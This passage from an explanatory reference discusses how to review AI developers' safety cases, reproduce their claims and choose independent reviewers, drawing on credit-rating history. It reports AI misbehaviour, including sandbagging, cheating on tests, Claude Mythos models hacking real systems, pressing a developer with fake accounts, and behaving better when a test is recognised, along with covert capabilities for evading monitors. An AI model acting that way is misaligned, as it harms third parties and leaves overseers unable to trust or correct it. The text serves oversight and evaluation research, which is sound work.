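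Bloomfield and his colleague John Rushby set out the method behind the review in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They define a counter-case more ambitiously, as an argument that the main claim is false. For M, that would mean arguing that the model will help an untrained person make a pathogen. The counter-cases against DeepMind's argument are meant to show only that its conclusion had not been justified. That is the fairer test when the developer has the burden of proof, but a counter-case can pass it much more easily, so passing it provides little evidence about how dangerous the model is.

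The first counter-case was that tests of behaviour can't establish that a dangerous ability is absent. The model might be deliberately doing badly on the tests (sandbagging), and DeepMind had no evidence to rule this out. The reviewers added that other industries typically demand failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. If that means one failure per billion uses, reaching 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion uses without a failure.

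The second objection was to DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could switch it off. It had compared the model with a human employee, but a model can work faster than a person and produce more than anyone could review, and thousands of copies can share the same flaw. People also come to trust a machine that is usually right and to ignore alarms that are usually false.

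*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also concludes that DeepMind's "inability" argument was really an argument about control, because it assumed that people would oversee the model. Unlike a genuine inability argument, which would hold wherever the model ran, an argument about control holds only where the same controls are in place. A customer who builds the model into another product therefore can't rely on DeepMind's argument.

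The third counter-case was that DeepMind had defended only the product. It had not shown that results for one version would still hold after an update, that its testing software was sound, or that managers would resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight. Other safety-critical industries require evidence about the organisation as well as the product.

The second counter-case is the most useful of the three because DeepMind could answer it by describing and testing its oversight. The first and third would apply to almost any safety case a frontier developer has published. They help a regulator decide whether present methods can justify a high-stakes deployment at all, but they don't help much to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

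A reviewer who looks for enough objections will also reject some sound arguments. The first counter-case contains six objections, and the reviewers treated any sufficiently strong one as enough to defeat DeepMind's claim. If each of six objections independently had a 10% chance of seeming decisive against a sound safety case, reviewers would reject 47% of sound safety cases. A developer that runs several tests and reports the best one makes the opposite error. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that excessive caution can lead to the rejection of good systems. A reviewer should therefore let the developer answer each objection before counting it.

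### How much weight the review deserves

The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, so outsiders don't know how many of the objections DeepMind could have answered. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report involved the developer more, because Anthropic supplied private material and METR expected it to correct some of the wording. Barrett and colleagues often noted that the published material lacked a document, such as a hazard log or a description of the complete system. DeepMind may have had these documents without publishing them, so their absence is a good reason to ask for them but only weak evidence that DeepMind never did the work.

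The reviewers also had an interest in the outcome. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and the reviewers conclude that it succeeded in bringing out important concerns. Nobody gave the same safety case to a second team using a different method, so it is hard to judge how much the method contributed. The reviewers report that many of their eventual findings were already in their notes from the first reading, particularly those of the more experienced members. They had studied the method the week before, but experience may have mattered more.

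Four person-months is a modest amount of work for a large company or a regulator, but the elapsed time is a bigger problem. DeepMind expected its argument to apply for about four months to the immediate successors of the models it had tested, and a single round of review took three months. The review came out 11 months after the safety case. Starting with the steps that take the least work would help. The reviewers say that, with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early with a list of missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

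AI may also shorten the search for defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses a collection of 171 AI-generated objections to two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores automated review more broadly. Producing objections this way takes little effort, but someone still has to decide which ones matter to the case's conclusion, and a list of 171 could make that slower.

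### Standards from aircraft and reactors

The reviewers judged DeepMind's document by the standards for a decision to deploy, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They listed 14 purposes it might have served, from supporting the release of Gemini 2.5 to heading off regulation. DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and it would be unfair to fault a research paper for lacking the hazard log expected of a nuclear plant. But DeepMind also cited the paper in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model to the public. Readers who take the paper as evidence that the model was safe to use should expect it to meet the standards for deployment.

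Assurance engineers, who specialise in showing that dangerous systems are safe enough, think that AI safety cases in general use the term without following enough of the practice behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object most to the timing. AI researchers usually propose to write a safety case once a model exists, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many later checks. M's developer would follow the engineers' approach if, before it had a finished model to defend, it removed dangerous biology from the training data, recorded what it had removed and tested the effect.

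The Nimrod safety case shows why timing matters. The aircraft had already been flying for decades when the case was written, and its writers treated that record as proof that it was safe. A developer that has already paid to train a model is in a similar position. OpenAI's proposal in September 2026 to require safety documentation during training runs would partly address this problem, but only if the documents could still change what the company did.

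Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers construct their arguments. One published template places test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's safety case. Reviewers can easily check for this gap by asking, wherever a test result supports a claim, for the sentence that explains why a real attack would resemble the test. Without such explanations, a safety case can become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", a document that reassures people without making anything safer.

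The two groups may disagree about counter-cases. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety. Some AI researchers have since suggested that developers submit a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point is a strong reason against a counter-case written by an outsider, because it leaves the developer's document unchanged and gives the decision-maker something to compare it with.

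Their own proposal also lacks evidence. They admit that many of the numerical methods used in other industries will probably work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier models. Their worked example covers weapons and deceptive models, but it has placeholders such as "X%" where the results should go. The example shows how a developer could lay out a better argument, but it doesn't show that the layout would reveal a danger that testing had missed. Decades of experience and formal rules don't guarantee a sound safety case either, since the industry that produced the Nimrod's had both.

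### The risk of punishing openness

DeepMind published an unusually explicit argument, named many of its weaknesses and released its tests for others to use. Reviewers responded with a long public list of faults. A rival that published a page of assurances would have given them far less to criticise, and its managers might conclude that publishing less was wiser. Barrett and colleagues recognised that their criticism might discourage developers from publishing, and tried to keep it constructive. They also suggest that safety cases should carry the company's name instead of employees' names, so that criticism is easier to give and to accept.

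The number of defeaters is a poor score for comparing developers, because it rises with how much a developer discloses and how long the reviewers look. It is better to count how many of the claims each safety case depends on are stated clearly enough to test, and how many of those still stand after the developer has replied. A developer that offers only general assurances would score close to zero, because it has given reviewers almost nothing to test.

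## Choosing which claims to reproduce independently

Objections show where a safety case might be wrong, but someone has to run a test to find out whether it is. Few reviewers can test everything. DeepMind's reviewers spent three months reading and disputing a single paper, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. A reviewer therefore has to pick a few claims to have reproduced independently, meaning by someone with no stake in the result. The tests that are easiest to repeat, or that the developer offers to share, are often not the most important.

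### Four depths of check

Suppose the developer of M, the invented chat model, reports that M gave harmful answers to 4 of 200 dangerous questions. An outsider could check this in four ways:

- **Recompute the result.** The reviewer takes the developer's record of the 200 answers and counts again.
- **Re-run the test.** The reviewer puts the same questions to the same version of M and marks the answers by the same rules.
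- **Test the claim another way.** The reviewer hires biologists to get dangerous help from M by any means they like.
- **Ask a new question.** The reviewer asks something the developer did not, such as whether anyone can reach M without passing through its filter.

Recomputing the results would expose crashes that the developer had counted as refusals. Re-running the tests would also expose faults in the testing software, but it would reuse any badly chosen questions. Biologists using their own methods might avoid that problem, though they would still be testing M with its filter on. Only the new question would reveal a route around the filter.

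Just assembling records for an outside reviewer can expose a serious error. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking skills, had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that its search had missed a set. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

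The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, sorts outside assessments differently. "Confirmation" examines the developer's own tests and reasoning. "Robustness" means that outsiders apply methods of their own. "Supplementation" means that they lend the developer expertise or staff. The four depths fit these categories only roughly:

| Check | Nearest Forum category | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
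|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the result | Confirmation | Miscounts and missing results | Faults in the original data |
| Re-run the test | Confirmation, as "replication testing" | Software faults and lucky runs | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Test the claim another way | Robustness | Weak or narrow testing | Dangers outside the claim |
| Ask a new question | Partly confirmation, partly robustness | Dangers and routes the developer overlooked | Errors in the claims already made |

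Supplementation has no row because it adds to the developer's testing instead of checking it. A developer that writes "external experts took part in our assessment" may mean only supplementation. Confirmation stays within the developer's own framework, so a company could arrange several confirmations without anyone asking an unwelcome question.

The Forum says that assessors with limited resources usually repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The last two are good reasons. Surprise is a worse guide because developers have probably already rechecked surprising bad results. Assessors should therefore also repeat some good results that everyone expected.

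### When a repeat gives a different answer

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and found that it solved about 10%.

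This did not show that OpenAI had made up its figure. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model between the tests, tuning it for speed and everyday use. Its December chart included a lower score, from a less generous setting, that roughly matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI was also not completely independent, since OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.

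Both scores could be right, but for different claims. The higher one described what o3 could do with a great deal of computing power, and the lower one was closer to what customers got. OpenAI was advertising an ability, so it benefited from testing with more computing power. A developer arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous would benefit from testing with less, and its reviewer should care more about the higher score.

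Chance can also produce a gap between the developer's result and the reviewer's, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If it gives four harmful answers in the first run of 200 questions and eight in the second, chance alone could explain the difference. The reviewer and the developer should agree beforehand on the model version, the computing power, the scoring rules and how large a difference would count as a failure. Otherwise the developer can explain away any result it dislikes, and the reviewer can treat ordinary variation as evidence of wrongdoing.

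### A rule for ranking claims

A reviewer can rank possible checks with a simple formula:

priority = chance the claim is wrong × chance the verdict changes if it is × chance the reproduction would show it ÷ cost

The reviewer first has to decide which verdict to test, such as the risk rating or the decision to release the model, because an error that moves the rating from "very low" to "low" may not affect the release decision. Multiplying the three chances together gives the chance that the check will overturn the chosen verdict. Dividing the result by the number of weeks the check takes gives the chance per week of work.

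One claim in M's safety case is that the filter blocks dangerous questions. The reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that this is wrong. If it is, the reviewer sees a 90% chance that the verdict would change and a 70% chance that new testers would discover the problem in three weeks. Another claim is that the company spots and bans people who keep trying. The reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that this is wrong, but only a 10% chance that the verdict would change if it were. Checking the records would take one week and have a 70% chance of revealing an error if there is one.

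| Claim | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks dangerous questions | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ 3 | 0.042 |
| The company bans people who keep trying | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 ÷ 1 | 0.028 |

The claim about the filter comes first, although the claim about bans is twice as likely to be wrong and takes a third of the time to check. A reviewer who only wanted to find mistakes would start with the claim about bans and would probably find one, but the mistake would rarely matter.

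These inputs are guesses, so the reviewer should check how much they can change before the ranking changes. The two claims rank equally if the chance that the filter claim is wrong falls from 20% to about 13%. If that seems plausible, neither claim clearly has priority.

The formula also helps the reviewer choose how thoroughly to check a claim. Suppose that re-running the developer's own test of the filter would take one week but have only a 30% chance of exposing an error. Its priority is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ 1, or 0.054, so the reviewer should do it before hiring new testers. The formula doesn't show when to stop, though. A clean re-run would lower the chance that the filter claim is wrong only from 20% to 15%, whereas a clean result from the new testers would lower it to 7%.

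Reviewers can easily overestimate how likely a reproduction is to reveal an error. When METR made its own estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up, the interval ran from about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz. That was too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below two.

The formula treats every wrong verdict as equally bad. If one error could lead to a pandemic and another to a modest rise in fraud, the reviewer should also multiply by the size of the harm. A developer that knows the ranking may be careful only with the claims near the top, so the reviewer should pick one or two lower-ranked claims at random and not announce them in advance.

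### How discretion and secrecy make errors more likely

The more freedom the developer had in producing a result, the more likely the claim is to be wrong. In the earlier discount calculation, after a reported pass, the model had an 18% chance of being unsafe if the developer had one version of the test to try, and a 40% chance if it had five. All else being equal, having five versions more than doubles the priority of checking the claim.

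Secrecy also raises the chance of error, because outsiders can't check data they can't see. Suppose one claim in five is wrong when the developer first makes it, and outsiders expose half of the errors when the data are public. A public claim that nobody has refuted then has about an 11% chance of being wrong, while a private one still has a 20% chance.

Secrecy also makes checks take more time and effort, which can distort the ranking. If M's developer takes two months to hand over its logs, the claim drops down the list, and the developer has protected its weakest claim by being uncooperative. The reviewer should therefore estimate the time and effort as if the developer had given prompt access, and ask for that access.

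### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A model can seem safe because testers did not try hard enough to bring out everything it can do, an effort called elicitation. If the model can complete a dangerous task once in every 50 attempts, testers who make 20 attempts will miss the ability two times out of three. About 150 attempts would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Better tools, more computing power and a skilled user could also raise the model's success rate.

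Re-running the developer's test is a poor way to check whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit a capability, because it repeats any weakness in the original effort. The reviewer should use other methods and people who want to succeed in eliciting the capability. A single success refutes the developer's claim that the model lacks the capability, but a failure supports that claim only to the extent that the reviewer's effort was serious.

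Even good testers may fail to find a model's limits. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to put a quick upper bound on its abilities. The tasks couldn't provide one because the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR nevertheless judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and on a little further evidence from Anthropic. The judgement was reasonable, but much less secure than it would have been if the model had failed tasks of the right difficulty.

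Anthropic said in its August report, quoted by Axios, that it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Repeating such tests has almost no chance of exposing an error, so the money is better spent on writing harder ones.

Some outside evaluators reproduce few of the developer's results. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed all this, and its opinion is still useful, but it is not a second measurement of those 212 scores.

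A model might also hide an ability by underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge this unlikely, and also revealed many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing the model's reasoning takes little extra work once the tests have been run, but it works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

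### Claims that a safeguard works and is switched on

A safeguard has to be strong enough to stop an attack and cover every route to the model. Developers and outside testers put most of their effort into strength, but the largest known failure was a gap in coverage.

In its February report, Anthropic listed the protections meant to stop its stronger models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, including filters it had tested through bug bounties and simulated attacks, and individual vetting of users exempt from the filters. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The report came out during an eleven-month period when the filters were off on the platforms contractors used to rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, but many had no process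 that could have stopped a would-be attacker.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use that switched off both the filters and the logging, so none of the traffic reached Anthropic's normal review. A reviewer could have found the problem by sending a test request through the contractors' platform to see whether the filter blocked it. Recomputing the results from the logs would have shown nothing wrong, and repeating the simulated attacks would have tested the filters only where they were running.

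Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

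An outsider could reproduce that review with fairly little work. Rereading the 62 transcripts would show whether Anthropic's staff had been too lenient, but any misuse that Sonnet 5 missed would be among the unflagged exchanges. A random sample of those would not help much, because if a reviewer read 3,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 133,000 exchanges. It would be better to hide some known dangerous conversations in the data and count how many Sonnet 5 flags.

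The same platforms had a second failure. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview with no biological filter. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It admitted that discovering the eleven-month gap made other unknown problems of this kind more likely, and it raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

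These failures are a good reason to check coverage early. According to M's safety case, every public request passes through the filter. Suppose this claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would change the verdict 90% of the time. Sending test requests through each known route might take half a week and have an 80% chance of finding a gap if one exists. The priority is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 0.144, more than three times that of testing the filter's strength.

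The test requests can check only the routes that the reviewer knows about. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer should therefore compare the number of requests that M's servers answered with the number that the filter examined. If the servers answered more requests than the filter examined, some requests are bypassing the filter, even if nobody knows how.

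### Claims that a model is well aligned

To test for misalignment, developers put a model in situations where it could misbehave, but the model may recognise the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of situations that it believes are real and 1% of those that it believes are tests, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. The developer will measure a rate of 1.9%, and a reviewer who repeats the test will get the same result. Both will be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

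The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking test, and the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain the improvement, or the newer models may be more aware that they are being tested. More tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

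A better method is to change how real the situation looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with one of the four break-ins, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that programmers use to install most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic's admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic has published the transcript, so outsiders can try their own edits with little effort.

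Reviewers should also ask whether the tests appeared in the model's training data. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review its August report for omissions. According to The Next Web, the omissions it found included repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and the leak of some tests into the training data. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A Claude model is hardly an independent reviewer of Claude models, but the criticism was specific enough for an outsider to check against the training records. If the leak affected the alignment tests, a reviewer would need new ones.

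### Claims about monitoring and about the list of threats

Developers often argue that even if a model misbehaved, staff or automated monitors would notice in time. Outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, so a reviewer should not accept such a claim just because the developer describes its monitors in detail.

A developer's claim to have thought of every important threat is harder to reproduce because there is no test to repeat. Anthropic's August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, from weakening safety research to influencing major governments. thezvi objects that having answers to eight known threats gives little reassurance about others, unless the eight are like exam questions the developer had not prepared for. He also notes that the report excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, although much of the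 damage in OpenAI's incidents was a side effect of what its models were trying to do.

A second team can write its own list of threats before seeing the developer's, as DeepMind's reviewers recommended. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many threats both have missed. Suppose the developer lists eight threats, the second team lists ten, and five appear on both lists. The developer found half of the second team's threats, so it may have found about half of all threats. That would make 16 in total, of which the two teams have named 13. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

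The estimate assumes that the two teams worked independently and that every threat was equally easy to think of. In practice, people in the same field think of the same obvious threats, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. The reviewer can also check whether real incidents each fit an item on the developer's list.

### Ranking the claims in Anthropic's August report

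The misalignment section of the August report is a good subject for the ranking because Anthropic numbers its eight main claims. Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from unknown misalignment, which may be pervasive (across a broad range of situations) or context-dependent (only in particular ones). For each kind, the company considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. It concludes that the overall risk is low.

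In October, METR published an outside opinion on this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

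The review examined Anthropic's argument but did not reproduce its tests, so it is more useful for deciding what to test next than as proof that any claim is true. The table ranks the claims by the formula above. The verdict at stake is the "low" rating. The estimates and ranking are this reference's own, not METR's or Anthropic's. Each calculation lists the terms in the formula's order, with cost in relative units.

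| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Calculation | Priority | How METR's review bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 3 | 0.036 | METR agreed with the rating mainly because abilities were limited |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 | 0.030 | METR did not rely mainly on alignment |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ 2 | 0.028 | METR thought monitoring weaker than it appeared, but still accepted "low" |
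| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 0.020 | Limited abilities would also reduce threats missing from the list |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 3 | 0.015 | METR found the evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 3 | 0.008 | The same criticism applies, though pervasive misalignment is easier to notice |
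| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 2 | 0.005 | Limited abilities would help here too |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 2 | 0.004 | METR did not rely mainly on safeguards |

Claim 1 comes first because so much depends on it. Covert capabilities are the skills a model would need to evade oversight deliberately, such as reasoning without leaving a trace in its written thoughts. If models had them, the absence of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety, and thezvi points out that Anthropic itself concedes many of its other claims would fail. An outside team could give the models a secret task and check whether they can finish it without revealing it in their reasoning or actions. The estimated chance of exposing an error is only 60%, because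 a model that is good at hiding might also hide this skill from the testers.

Claim 2 takes little effort to check because the transcripts already exist. Two weeks after the risk report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts from the UK institute's test. Outsiders could read the transcripts from both the break-ins and the test, and judge whether the models were merely overeager. If they were, that would support Anthropic's view that the expected catastrophic harm is low.

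Claim 5 is more likely to be wrong than either of these. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour in time, because it overlooked the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search. METR thought poorly of the monitoring but still accepted the rating, which suggests that weak monitoring alone would not change the verdict for these models. That would not hold for a more capable model, and Claim 5 might then become the first claim to reproduce.

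Claim 6 comes last because an error in it would matter only if Claim 3 were also false. In rejecting Claim 6 outright, thezvi makes the sound objection that misalignment that had escaped detection would probably escape the safeguards too. Anthropic also said that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating and that it chose "low" because of uncertainty after the recent incidents, so one of the weaker claims could fail without making the published rating wrong.

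The top three priorities are too close for their order to mean much. The gap between them and the bottom three is more reliable, since Claim 6's priority would have to rise ninefold to reach the top. Checking the top three claims would take a third of the work of checking all eight and give about 60% of the total chance of overturning the verdict, ignoring overlaps between claims. If Claim 1 reproduces cleanly, the chance that it is wrong would fall from 20% to about 9%. That result would also change the rest of the list by making Claims 3 and 4 more believable, because models that can't hide misbehaviour are more likely to have revealed it already.

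Anthropic would have to define its terms before any of this work begins. Cotra has objected that the claims are too vague to verify, and phrases such as "somewhat likely" don't give a reviewer a definite result to reproduce. For Claim 1, the company could state how complex a secret task must be, and how often a model must complete it, for the model's covert capabilities to count as strong. The outside team would then know what result would refute the claim.

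## Appointing and paying the reviewer: evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits

AI developers have mostly chosen who carries out these checks. An accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. It doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules. Finance and pollution control offer decades of experience with reviewers picked and paid by the party they review.

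### Why borrowers pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Investors once bought ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) instead and gave investors the ratings for free. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite an observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying. A published review of a safety case has the same problem, because its readers don't need to pay for it.

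In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% on most deals, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond. A better rating lets the issuer borrow more cheaply, so the issuer would rather hire a generous agency than an accurate one.

An issuer can also shop for ratings by sounding out several agencies and hiring the most favourable. An AI developer could do the same with reviewers, which would be like running several versions of a test and reporting only the best result.

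### S&P's ratings before and after 1974

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

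The rise in S&P's ratings averaged about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. The effect is modest, and S&P may have been too strict before. Issuers that paid may also have told S&P more about their finances. But the published version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found the increase only where the conflict of interest was greater, as measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Neither explanation accounts for that pattern very well.

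### Adding to the AAA portion

The agencies had more room for judgement with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that investors buy claims on in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. Banks that put CDOs together wanted as much of each one as possible to be rated AAA.

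Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that received the rating. The agency gave a larger AAA share than its model in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the agency raised the share from 42.6% to 69.4%, while in the highest fifth it added almost nothing.

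The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, and good reasons for overruling the model, such as the managers' experience or protections like insurance, did not explain the adjustments. Banks could also put pressure on the agency. They could run its software before asking for a rating, and if they disagreed with the agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), adds that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. Together, the adjustments and the looser standard left the average AAA tranche with the protection against losses expected of BBB, near the bottom of what many cautious investors may hold.

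Another study, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found signs of shopping (summarised in Ichimura, 2009). Tranches that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were larger, as one would expect if some issuers had stopped looking once they had a good rating. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had together written off more than $93 billion on CDOs of this kind. In 2011 a US Senate investigation reported that the agencies had cut to junk the great majority of AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

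### More competition, worse ratings

Regulators had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds, where Moody's and S&P faced growing competition from a third agency, Fitch. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could see how Moody's and S&P reacted to more or less competition.

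Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies' ratings were higher, matched bond prices less closely and predicted default less accurately. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think ratings predicted defaults less well where Fitch expanded because competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so its reason to protect one. Defaults in those industries were probably not already harder to predict, because figures from company accounts predicted them just as well there. Issuers shopping for the best rating is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether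 or not the issuer pays.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Analysts also find out sooner than rating agencies whether they were right. The stock analyst is the better model for an AI reviewer, but a reviewer whom the developer pays for an opinion on rare catastrophes is more like a rating agency.

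### The case for reputation, and other causes of 2008

The agencies replied that nobody would buy ratings from an agency that investors didn't trust. S&P said that "reputation is more important than revenues". A study of ratings from 1997 to 2002, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) also defends the issuer-pays model, noting that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

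Inflated grades that still rank bonds correctly are enough for an investor who can adjust for the inflation, but not for a rule with a fixed limit, such as one that lets a pension fund hold only investment-grade bonds. A regulator who must approve or refuse an AI model also applies a fixed limit.

The failures of 2008 also had other causes. Griffin and Tang mention unrealistic assumptions about house prices, careless lending, fraud by people arranging mortgages, and programming errors. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis on 735 CDOs, mainly blames the poor quality of American home loans from 2006 and 2007. An honest agency with the same bad data would have made many of the same mistakes. But these causes don't explain S&P's ratings in 1974 or corporate ratings in the industries where Fitch grew. Having issuers pay for ratings was probably not the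 main cause of the crash, but it did push ratings in their favour.

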